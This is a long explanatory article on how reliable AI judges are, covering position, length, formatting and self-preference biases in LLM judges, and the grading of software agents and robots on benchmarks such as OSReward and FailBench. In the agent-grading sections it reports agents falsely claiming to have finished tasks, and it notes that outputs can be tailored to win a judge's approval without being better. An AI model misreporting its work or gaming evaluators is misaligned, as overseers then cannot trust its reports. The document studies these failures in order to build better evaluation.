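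Soumik therefore advises against swapping the order of the answers on data like LLMBar, but the drop in accuracy mostly reflects how the test counts ties. If a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, and only one answer is right, then it is right in one order and wrong in the other. A single run therefore scores about half of these pairs as correct by luck, while recording a tie scores none of them as correct. GPT-4o's drop of 11.1 points suggests that it changed its verdict on roughly a fifth of the pairs, which anyone relying on it would want to know. Those pairs remain undecided, and someone who needs a decision on each would need a better judge or a person to make it.

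Zarei and colleagues made reversals less frequent by letting the judge answer "equal" and having it reflect on each criterion separately before deciding. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. Part of the reduction may come from pairs that the judge now calls equal both times. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether the remaining preferences became more accurate. Developers can also train judges to be consistent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a judge for reaching the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct.

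### Padding and restyling an answer

To test a judge for length bias, the evaluator pads an answer without adding information and asks the judge to compare the two versions. Counting how often the longer answer wins isn't enough, because longer answers often contain more and deserve to win. As a control, the evaluator also cuts a complete answer short and checks that the judge prefers the full one. To test for formatting bias, the evaluator presents the same content once as plain prose and once in Markdown, the notation that chatbots use for headings, bold type and bullet points.

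Soumik built 50 padded pairs, with the long version about 2.8 times as long as the short one, 25 shortened pairs, and a set of restyled pairs. The table shows the share of pairs where the judge preferred the padded or Markdown version, minus the share where it preferred the other version. An unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Padded version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
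| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

All five judges preferred the complete answer on 88% to 100% of the shortened pairs, so they notice missing content, but three also reward padding. Most of the judges favour Markdown more strongly than padding, and more strongly than human readers do. On 30 of the restyled pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two people are a small sample, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

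Norman and colleagues found less sign of length bias. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for padding in Soumik's test, both had correlations below the median of the 21. Soumik's padded pairs are better evidence, because ordinary answers also differ in quality, and the correlation can't separate the effect of quality from that of length. However, Soumik tested no model from 2026, and the newest judges may do better.

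The most direct remedy for length bias is to make the answers equally long. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer of two summaries won 74% of the decided comparisons at their original lengths. Asking for a certain length didn't work well, since only 7% to 60% of first drafts came within a tenth of the target, depending on the model. The researchers had a program count the words in each draft and return it to the model with the count until it fit. The longer summary then won 57% of the time. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, because a longer summary can cover more of the article. This remedy works only if the evaluator can have the outputs rewritten.

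Formatting is easier to equalise, because a program can strip it from both answers before the judge sees them. Telling the judge to reason step by step helps less, lowering the Markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. None of the prompts and procedures that Soumik compared reduced length bias in every judge. Because judges respond to features like length and formatting, people and AI systems can write outputs that win a judge's approval without being any better.

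### Comparing a judge's verdicts on its own answers with reference labels

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. A strong model's own answers may in fact be better, so the test needs pairs with reference labels showing which answer is better. Suppose the labels favour a model's answer in 60 of 100 pairs. As judge, the model picks its own answer in 54 of those 60 pairs and in 12 of the other 40, which gives it 66 wins instead of 60.

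*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) splits this excess into two parts:

excess = (share of pairs lost × rate of picking its own answer anyway) − (share of pairs won × rate of rejecting its own answer).

Here the judge overstates its own win rate by 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. That net figure combines 12 undeserved wins per 100 comparisons with 6 deserved wins that the judge missed. The harm comes from the judge picking its own answer in 30% of the cases where that answer is worse.

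Even those 30% aren't necessarily favouritism, since the judge may find these pairs hard. An unrelated judge of similar accuracy should therefore grade the same 40 pairs. If it also gives the first model 11 undeserved wins, favouritism explains little. The reference labels should come from people or an automatic check. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, which would hide any preference these models share with the judge being tested.

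Position bias can also look like self-preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Gemma disagreed with a panel balanced across model families on 58.3% of comparisons. It often reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped, which suggests that it mostly chose whichever answer came first rather than favouring its own family. The swap test should therefore come before any test for self-preference.

Estimates of self-preference vary with the method. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that more capable ones weren't less biased, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Zarei and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that both wrote and judged summaries, with the other judges and found no self-preference. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), judges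 favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models make selections instead of writing text, so that writing style couldn't affect the scores. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they showed no self-preference. But labelling a selection "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

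Evaluators should therefore remove model names and other signs of authorship before judging. This won't remove a judge's preference for its own style, so they should also use a judge from an unrelated family. An unrelated judge can still be biased towards particular families, as GPT-6 Luna was towards Anthropic's systems in Han and Kim's study, so the comparison with reference labels should cover every family of models in the test.

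### Checking whether judges make the same mistakes

Models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train one model on the outputs of another, so several models will probably learn any misconception that is common in that text. A judge that shares a misconception with the model it grades will tend to accept the resulting wrong answer, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did with its own mistakes on the JudgeBench questions. This differs from favouritism because the judge needn't recognise which model wrote the answer. A second judge built on the same base model, or trained on the same data, is likely to accept the same wrong answers.

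To measure how much two judges' errors overlap, the evaluator runs both on labelled items and counts the items that both get wrong. If each judge is wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 12% instead, the correlation between their errors is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

This correlation limits what a panel can add. By the same reasoning that reduced SummEval's 1,600 summaries to 640 independent ones, N judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information as

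N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At ρ = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 and nine are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. At ρ = 0.1, nine are worth 5. Choosing judges that fail on different items is therefore more useful than adding more of them.

### Rerunning the item, rewording the prompt and changing the scale

The simplest test of stability is to run the same judge on the same item several times, with any stored responses switched off. The result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Verdicts can still vary at temperature 0, as Zarei and colleagues note of their two reasoning judges.

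Averaging several runs removes some of the noise when verdicts vary, but it can't correct an error that the judge repeats every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* showed this in September 2026. Two small open models that run locally, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so noise in the human scores can't explain much of the judges' disagreement with them.

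| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the people's average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score above the people's, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |
| Correlation on mathematics only | 0.026 | 0.506 |

LLaMA-3-8B was more repeatable than the other judge but less accurate. Subtracting 23 points from each of its scores would correct the average but not the order of the answers. The two judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either judge's did with people's, so a developer who checked one judge against the other would have been too confident in both. Both judges date from 2024, and the answers came from a very weak model, a version of GPT-2, so the error sizes are weak evidence of how large current judges' errors are. But a newer judge can also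 be repeatable and biased. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and one of the strongest position biases.

To test sensitivity to wording, the evaluator writes several prompts with the same meaning and compares the verdicts. For example, one prompt can ask which answer is better and another which is worse. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* cites evidence that words such as "more" and "less" steer models' answers to logically equivalent mathematics questions. However, a judge that always chooses answer A is perfectly consistent across wordings, and its bias shows up only when the evaluator swaps the answers. Soumik mentions JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark of reworded prompts, in which eight of nine judges showed this pattern in pairwise tasks.

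When the judge gives scores, the evaluator can also change the scale, for example from 1–5 to 1–10, and check whether the ranking of the answers and the pass rate stay the same. The order of a rubric's criteria can matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering the criteria changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study. Shuffling the criteria for each item stops one fixed order from consistently favouring the same kind of answer.

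The reasons a judge gives for a verdict can be less stable than the verdict itself, according to *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of judges that check whether a model followed its instructions. The study recommends using ordinary code to check every rule it can, such as a word limit, and a judge only for the rest.

### Panels, rubrics and longer reasoning

A panel helps most when its members' errors are unrelated. Apollo Research (2026) found that combining several models beat asking the same model repeatedly. The MindTailor comparisons show why, because repetition there removed most of the random variation in each judge's results but not the difference between judges. Each judge compared every pair of replies six times, three times in each order, which left a margin of error of only about one percentage point on each win rate. But the method's win rate against the plainly prompted model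 was 75% with one judge and 56% with another.

Majority voting fails when most judges on a panel share a bias, such as the leniency they often show towards software agents or robots. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a panel of 14 judges that tended to accept invalid outputs. A majority vote reduced the worst error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges called it invalid reduced the worst error to 2.8%. This rule works because it offsets the panel's leniency. It would make an overly strict panel worse, so the threshold has to be chosen using labelled data. A statistical correction using labels for five sets of outputs, which took people about 200 hours to produce, reduced the worst error to 1.2%.

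Rubrics help less than their popularity suggests. In Soumik's tests, a rubric with five criteria changed agreement with people on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 8 points and changed the other judges' by 2 points or less. One reason may be that judges don't always follow the rubric. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) checked how well judges' scores for each criterion explained their overall verdicts, and found that many widely used judges departed from their rubrics. A developer can avoid this by having the judge score only the criteria and using a fixed formula to calculate the overall score. A rubric written for a single question, like the one about the sea snail, is more useful because it supplies knowledge the judge may lack.

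Step-by-step reasoning helps some judges much more than others. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%, and its accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. The other four judges gained at most 2 points on MT-Bench and 4 on LLMBar. Adding a rubric and judging each pair of answers in both orders raised agreement on MT-Bench to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest in the study, but barely helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo Research also found that turning on models' built-in reasoning improved small judges substantially but made little difference to the strongest ones. It notes that all its judges already had to write a detailed justification, which may have given the strong ones enough room to reason.

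### Google's guidance on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing AI judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance advises teams to run the judge several times on the same output and treat large swings in the score as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. It also advises them to compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most test items are valid. Finally, it recommends using several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models grading the same output.

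The advice on human experts matters most, because repeatability and agreement between models can both be high when the verdicts are wrong. Google also suggests that comparing models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review, but this works only for errors that the models don't share. Google's guidance mentions position bias, but its three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, don't include a swap test. Norman and colleagues include one in their minimum protocol, along with at least three reruns and two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. When repeatability exceeds 0.95, they say the evaluator should confirm that the judge picks the answer shown first between 40% and 60% of the time before calling it reliable.

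Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a separate Google guide for web developers, gives more specific instructions. Experts first write a rubric and label 30 to 50 outputs, revising the rubric until their agreement, measured by kappa, reaches at least 0.61. The developer then adjusts the judge's prompt until its precision and recall meet targets based on how harmful each kind of error is, and tests it on 15 to 20 new outputs. The developer repeats the process whenever the underlying model changes.

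This is a practical way to find an unclear rubric or a poor prompt, but the final test is too small to establish accuracy. If a judge gets 16 of 20 items right, its measured accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The guide also sets a standard of identical verdicts on every rerun. LLaMA-3-8B nearly met that standard, yet it scored answers 23 points too high.

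## Grading what software agents did on a computer

Software agents edit spreadsheets, fill in web forms and repair programs, either by operating the screen, mouse and keyboard or by typing commands. Their success depends on the state they leave the computer in, which the judge has to infer from a record of the attempt. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for such judges, the record contains the instruction, a screenshot before each step, the agent's reasoning and action at each step, and a final screenshot.

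The record of what an agent did can mislead a judge. A logged click may have missed its button, and the agent may wrongly report that it has finished. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, describe an episode in which the agent's account reads as if it had completed the task, but the one command the task required never appeared in the terminal. In another, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero although the source data weren't zero.

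Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what a judge misses when it sees only the user's request and the agent's final reply. A program inserted a single fault into each of a set of correct episodes from a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so no judge could tell these faulty episodes from the correct originals by the request and reply alone. A judge with 14 billion parameters flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty episodes, depending on the type, and flagged their originals at the same rates. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the originals, which here leaves zero. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these four types and none of 100 correct episodes. Failures that arise naturally are probably harder to spot than those inserted by a program.

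### How often failed attempts passed in OSReward

Sun and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models as judges on 1,019 episodes of agents working on the web, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. They recorded new episodes because existing benchmarks have flawed tasks and labels, which would have been hard to tell apart from the judges' errors. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions and kept the roughly 800 that their colleagues found clear and feasible. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted them, so the failures are mistakes that agents actually made.

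Three people independently labelled each episode after viewing every screenshot, thought and action. All three agreed on 75% of the episodes, and two senior reviewers discussed each of the others. The researchers discarded 109 episodes with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each episode they kept. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed it, and the judges' prompt contained the same rule.

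A hard subset contains 284 episodes, most of which the labellers had disagreed on, and 70% of which are failures. While selecting the subset, reviewers re-examined 373 candidates and corrected 18 labels, so even the careful original labelling was wrong in about 5% of the difficult cases.

Each judge read the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The table shows the percentage of failures each judge accepted and the percentage of successes it rejected. Sun and colleagues trained the judge in the last row from the model in the row above it.

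| Judge | All: failures passed | All: successes rejected | Hard: failures passed | Hard: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.2 | 3.4 | 55.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7 | 0.2 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.1 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 2.3 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0 | 13.4 | 42.4 | 33.7 |

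Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, both reach a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on the full set. On the hard subset, their scores drop to 0.70 and 0.67. Claude Opus 4.8's plain accuracy on that subset is 69.7%, the same as a program would get by always answering "failure".

Most of the 27 judges are lenient. Across all of them, false positives outnumber false negatives by three to one, and two thirds of all errors are accepting an unfinished task. Sun and colleagues write that this error makes up at least 48% of every judge's mistakes, but this can't be true of GPT-5.2, which by their own figures rejected about 119 successful attempts and passed only about 45 failed ones.

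They attribute the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. When they removed the agent's reasoning and actions from the record, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Replacing the last five screenshots with the last three, or with the first and the last two, shifted accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge at a temperature of 0.7.

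The comparison is uneven because it removes all of the text but only some of the screenshots. The drop in accuracy also shows that the judges need information in the text. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim that it had finished. The judges' prompt already included a general warning that such claims might be false, but that evidently isn't enough.

Other remedies helped little. More reasoning raised the accuracy of the weakest of four models by 2.8 points and that of the strongest by 0.4, and a majority vote of the top three judges added about a point. Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the episodes, but this is less encouraging than it sounds, because a pool of two programs, one always answering "success" and the other always "failure", would reach 100% on this measure.

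### What the trained judges gained

Judging all 1,019 episodes cost $45 with GPT-5.5 and between $86 and $100 with Claude Opus 4.8. That is affordable for a single evaluation, but a modest training run that uses verdicts as rewards needs 51,200 of them, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Sun and colleagues therefore trained two smaller judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models. They had a group of strong AI judges label many episodes, kept those on which the judges agreed almost unanimously, and trained on about 97,000 of the resulting examples. In a second stage, they rewarded the smaller judges for correct verdicts on about 3,100 further episodes, most of them failures that looked like successes. Selecting by agreement removes many labelling errors, but not those that all the strong judges share.

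OS-Shepherd-9B wrongly passes far fewer failed attempts than the model it is based on, and the training run would cost about $68 with it as the judge. Part of the improvement is just greater strictness, since it also rejects 33.7% of hard successes, up from 2.3%. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.79 to 0.86 on the full set and from 0.56 to 0.62 on the hard subset, where the gain closes less than half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. OS-Shepherd-35B reached 0.86 on the full set and 0.64 on the hard subset.

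Sun and colleagues write that OS-Shepherd-9B leads every similarly priced judge on the hard subset. This is true for plain accuracy, which favours strict judges when 70% of the items are failures. Gemini 3 Flash, which costs $2.02 for the full set against $1.36 for OS-Shepherd-9B, has higher balanced accuracy on both sets (0.88 and 0.65). OS-Shepherd-9B is still the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid false positives or needs to run the judge on their own hardware.

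### Testing whether a judge tracks what each action did

A model judging a long episode has to update its account of the situation after every action, which is called state tracking. If it loses track of which file is open, it may credit the agent with editing the right file when the agent edited the wrong one.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with GridWM-Judge, a benchmark of simple episodes in a grid world. In one type of episode, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. The simulator then produces a matching failure by moving or removing the goal before the episode starts and replaying the same actions. Because the actions are identical in both versions, the judge has to notice what they achieved. A third version hides some early evidence, such as the key before the agent picks it up, without changing the outcome.

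The benchmark has five tasks. In one, the model describes a single picture. In another, it names the first object the agent picked up and says whether the agent is still holding it. In a third, it sees the current picture and an action, and chooses the next picture from four candidates. In the other two, it judges whether an episode succeeded. One of these varies how the episode is presented, and the other includes a successful example so that the model can infer the goal.

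The ten models in the main test chose the correct next picture 17% to 28% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. With only 103 questions, all ten results are consistent with guessing. Hiding the action or replacing it with a wrong one made little difference, so the test provides no evidence that the models used the action.

The clearest results on whole episodes come from a larger run with 432 matched pairs, in which the judge saw a successful example before grading. The table shows the percentage of successes each judge accepted, the percentage of failures it rejected, and the percentage of pairs in which it did both. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would get 25% of pairs right.

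| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 64 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 53 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 93 | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 has a balanced accuracy of 0.63, but the figures imply that it gave both versions the same verdict in 61% of pairs and reversed the correct verdicts in another 7%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected almost everything here, but in OSReward it rejected only 2.5% of successes and passed 19.7% of failures. So the direction of a judge's bias depends on the task, the prompt and the model. In a smaller test with 98 pairs, asking Claude for a structured verdict raised the share of successes it accepted from 26% to 69%, and the share of pairs it got right from 22% to 54%.

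Much of the difficulty is in reading the pictures and inferring the goal. In another test with 98 pairs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with selected facts about each state, leaving out the goal and the outcome. The share of pairs judged correctly rose from 47% to 77% for GPT-5.4 and from 60% to 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With both pictures and facts, Gemini reached 99%. A judge that scores low on the pictures alone may therefore still be able to reason about actions.

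The problem remains with text when the history is long. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives language models a starting grid, explicit rules and a list of events, and asks for the complete final grid. The accuracy of the six models tested fell sharply as the list grew, and models that did about equally well on single events differed widely on long lists. A model that updates the state correctly 98% of the time would get through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, and OSReward has episodes of up to 100 steps. A judge's odds are better than this because it needs only the part of the state that the task concerns.

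### What shifting verdicts reveal about state tracking

A judge that tracks the state works out what happened and compares it with the task. Adding noise to the pictures, or opening the prompt with a remark that the agent may have failed, doesn't change what happened, so the verdict should stay the same. A changed verdict suggests weak state tracking, because either the judge relied on something other than the events or its reconstruction of them was so uncertain that a small disturbance changed the outcome.

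In GridWM-Judge, showing the frames in reverse order changed whether the verdict was correct in 21% of 1,080 matched comparisons. Noise did so in 12% and a different colour style in 9%. Some verdicts became correct and others became wrong, so average accuracy moved by at most 4 points, and none of the 180 separate comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Some of the changes may be random, like those that reruns produced in OSReward. In a 3D version of the test, alternative wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 75% to 59%, but Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for this figure.

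Stable verdicts don't prove that a judge is tracking state, since a judge that accepts every episode, as Qwen3-32B did in the larger run, is perfectly stable. An earlier abstract of *GridWM-Judge*, covering 13 models, reports that models better at predicting the next picture were sometimes less stable, because weaker ones gave nearly the same verdict every time. Matched successes and failures are therefore a better test of state tracking than rewording, because a judge can pass only by changing its verdict when the outcome changes.

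### Screenshots, logs and direct checks

Screenshots let a judge grade an agent without relying on the agent's account of its work. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train judges on key frames from a video of the screen, without the agent's reasoning or actions, so the same judge can grade any kind of agent. However, most frames look alike, and success may depend on one small detail. Screenshots also omit anything off screen, such as the contents of a saved file.

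Logs preserve typed text and commands that later screenshots no longer show, which is why removing the text from OSReward's records hurt grading most on web tasks. But an action log records what the agent attempted, which may differ from what the computer did. An error message or the output of a command is better evidence than the agent's comments, because the agent didn't write it.

A direct check is a program that inspects the computer after the agent finishes, for example by opening the saved spreadsheet and reading a cell. It can resolve questions that a screenshot can't, but someone has to write one for each task, and it can't run on a recording. A judge with access to the computer could choose what to inspect. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests such judges.

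Direct checks can also be wrong. XLANG, the group behind the OSWorld benchmark of desktop tasks, fixed more than 300 problems in it, including unreliable checks, ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. The newer benchmark described in Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 long tasks with about 27 checkpoints each. An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, so one faulty checkpoint can cause a flawless attempt to be marked as a failure.

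On web tasks, rule-based checks and AI judges tend to err in opposite directions. In 2025, experts reviewed 1,302 episodes from five web benchmarks, with agents built on four language models, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. The benchmarks' rules tended to count fewer successes than the experts did, which can happen when a rule accepts only one exact answer and rejects a valid alternative. OSReward's judges, by contrast, mostly counted too many. None of the 12 AI judges in the 2025 test did best on every benchmark.

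These opposite errors complicate any test that uses direct checks as reference labels. Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's checks and found that in 88% of the disagreements, the judge passed an episode that the check failed. Agreement fell from 76% on shorter episodes to 57% on those with more than 16 steps, probably in part because the last five screenshots can't show whether everything a long task required was done. But the judge was right where the check was too strict, so a person has to review a sample of the episodes that only the judge passed before counting them all as false positives.

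## Judging whether a robot completed its task

A program can often check whether a software agent succeeded by opening the file the agent saved. A real robot moves physical objects, such as items on a table, and usually the only record of the result is video. The judge therefore has to decide from images whether the robot completed the task it was given.

### Early judges and automatic testing

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated this decision as a yes-or-no question about a short clip. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on clips that people had labelled. Some clips showed a robot arm inserting or removing gears of three sizes. They compared Flamingo with image classifiers that a robotics team had trained separately for each of these six tasks.

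With the camera used in training, the classifiers reached a balanced accuracy of 97% to 99%, and Flamingo reached 82% to 96%. When the researchers switched to a camera on the other side of the workspace, three of the six classifiers fell to between 51% and 54%, close to guessing, while Flamingo lost at most 8 points on any task. Flamingo's performance dropped more on new tasks than with a new camera. In a simulated house, it scored 83% on new episodes of familiar tasks but only 59% on tasks absent from its training data. Without fine-tuning, it did little better than guessing.

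Not every VLM tolerated visual changes as well as Flamingo. *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* reports that MiniGPT-4, an open model, became accurate after fine-tuning on a handful of episodes from the setting where it would be used. It handled reworded instructions well but visual changes less well, and what it learned in one environment transferred poorly to another.

AutoEval, the system for testing robot policies around the clock, avoids the transfer problem by training a new judge for every scene. Zhou and colleagues keep the camera and lighting fixed and use a judge only once it is right on more than 95% of images. If it falls short, they collect the images it got wrong and retrain it.

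In a test of the whole system, AutoEval ran and scored 50 episodes for each combination of six policies and five tasks, and people ran and scored another 50. The success rates from AutoEval and from people had an average correlation of 0.942. This is a good result, but the policies differed so much that they were easy to rank. In the drawer-closing task, for example, people counted 49 successes for the best policy and none for the worst two. Across all 30 combinations, AutoEval counted 408 successes and people counted 379.

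Among weak policies, AutoEval and people disagreed most about Open π₀ on folding a cloth. AutoEval counted 12 successes in 50 episodes and ranked the policy second, while people counted 3 and ranked it fourth. Some of this gap may be due to chance, because the people scored different episodes.

Zhou and colleagues also reviewed 50 episodes in which the robot had to put a toy eggplant in a sink, and found three false positives, which they trace to failed resets. If the eggplant is still in the sink when the next attempt begins, a judge that looks only at the final image will report success whatever the robot does. Du and colleagues' rule for the gear tasks would catch this error, because it counts a success only if the first clip shows the task undone and the last shows it done.

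### FailBench

AutoEval shows that a judge can work well in a scene it was trained for. FailBench, published in September 2026, tests judges across many scenes. To build it, Navasardyan and colleagues examined about 30 collections of robot recordings and kept 14, of which 12 come from real robots and two from simulators. The benchmark has 2,197 episodes, with 1,021 successes and 1,176 failures. Most of the failures occurred naturally.

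The benchmark covers only execution failures, in which the robot tries to do the right thing and it doesn't work. It leaves out planning failures, such as setting out to wash a plate that should go in the cupboard. Each judge gets the instruction and the recording, either as video or as 32 evenly spaced frames, and answers whether the attempt succeeded. (Two of the sources provide only the first and last frames.)

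The 13 judges are six general models, two models trained for robotics and five models fine-tuned to detect robot failures or score robot attempts. The table shows their balanced accuracy. The average gives equal weight to each of the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. The other columns show four of those sources: RH20T (many kinds of teleoperated task), PhAIL (a policy moving items between bins), RoboFAC (staged failures) and REASSEMBLE (teleoperated assembly).

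| Judge | Type | Average | RH20T | PhAIL | RoboFAC | REASSEMBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | general | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | general | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
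| Guardian | failure detection | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | reward model | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robotics | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detection | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robotics | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | general | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
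| RoboFAC-7B | failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | failure detection | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Gemini 3 Flash has the highest average, at 0.77, so it misjudges roughly one episode in four. Without PhAIL, which has only 13 successes, it ties with Gemma-4-31B-it. When all episodes are pooled, Gemma leads by 0.76 to 0.74.

The same judge can do very well on one source and poorly on another. Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.90 on RoboFAC but 0.60 on RH20T. The 13 judges average about 0.60 on the real sources with organic failures and about 0.65 on those with staged or synthetic failures. This fits the concern that staged failures are easier to spot, but the sources also differ in robots, cameras and tasks.

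The 13 judges rank almost identically on the real and simulated sources (Spearman correlation 0.95). A test in a simulator can therefore identify the weak judges, but it is less useful for choosing among the good ones. On SimplerEnv, one of the two simulated sources, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scores 0.79, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash (0.72) and Gemma-4-31B-it (0.69).

### Why contact and viewpoint make judging hard

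The hardest source is REASSEMBLE, in which a person operates a robot arm by remote control to assemble and take apart small parts on a standard test board. In the main test, the judges averaged 0.52 on it and none scored above 0.60. Most were clearly no better than guessing. With 124 episodes, each score has a margin of error of about 0.09. The 0.60 limit is also approximate, since Gemma scored 0.61 instead of 0.58 when Navasardyan and colleagues ran it again with slightly different settings.

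In assembly, success often depends on whether two parts are fully in contact, which may be visible in only a few dozen pixels of a picture of the whole workspace. If a picture 640 pixels wide shows one metre of table, each pixel covers about 1.6 millimetres, so a plug that has stopped a millimetre short of its socket looks almost the same as one that is fully in. Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that judges may also lack knowledge of the particular board, but their results can't separate this from the difficulty of seeing small parts.

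The camera's position also makes judging harder. An arm that reaches down to place an object often hides it from an overhead camera. A camera on the wrist shows the gripper's jaws but may miss the destination. A single fixed camera conveys little depth, so an object in front of a box can appear to be inside it. Graesser and Xu name hidden objects, poor lighting and ambiguous instructions as the main complications, and add that a judge has to combine views from several cameras into one account of the scene.

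Adding a camera helps only if the judge reconciles the different views. In the grapes episode described earlier, Gemma relied on the one misleading view out of three.

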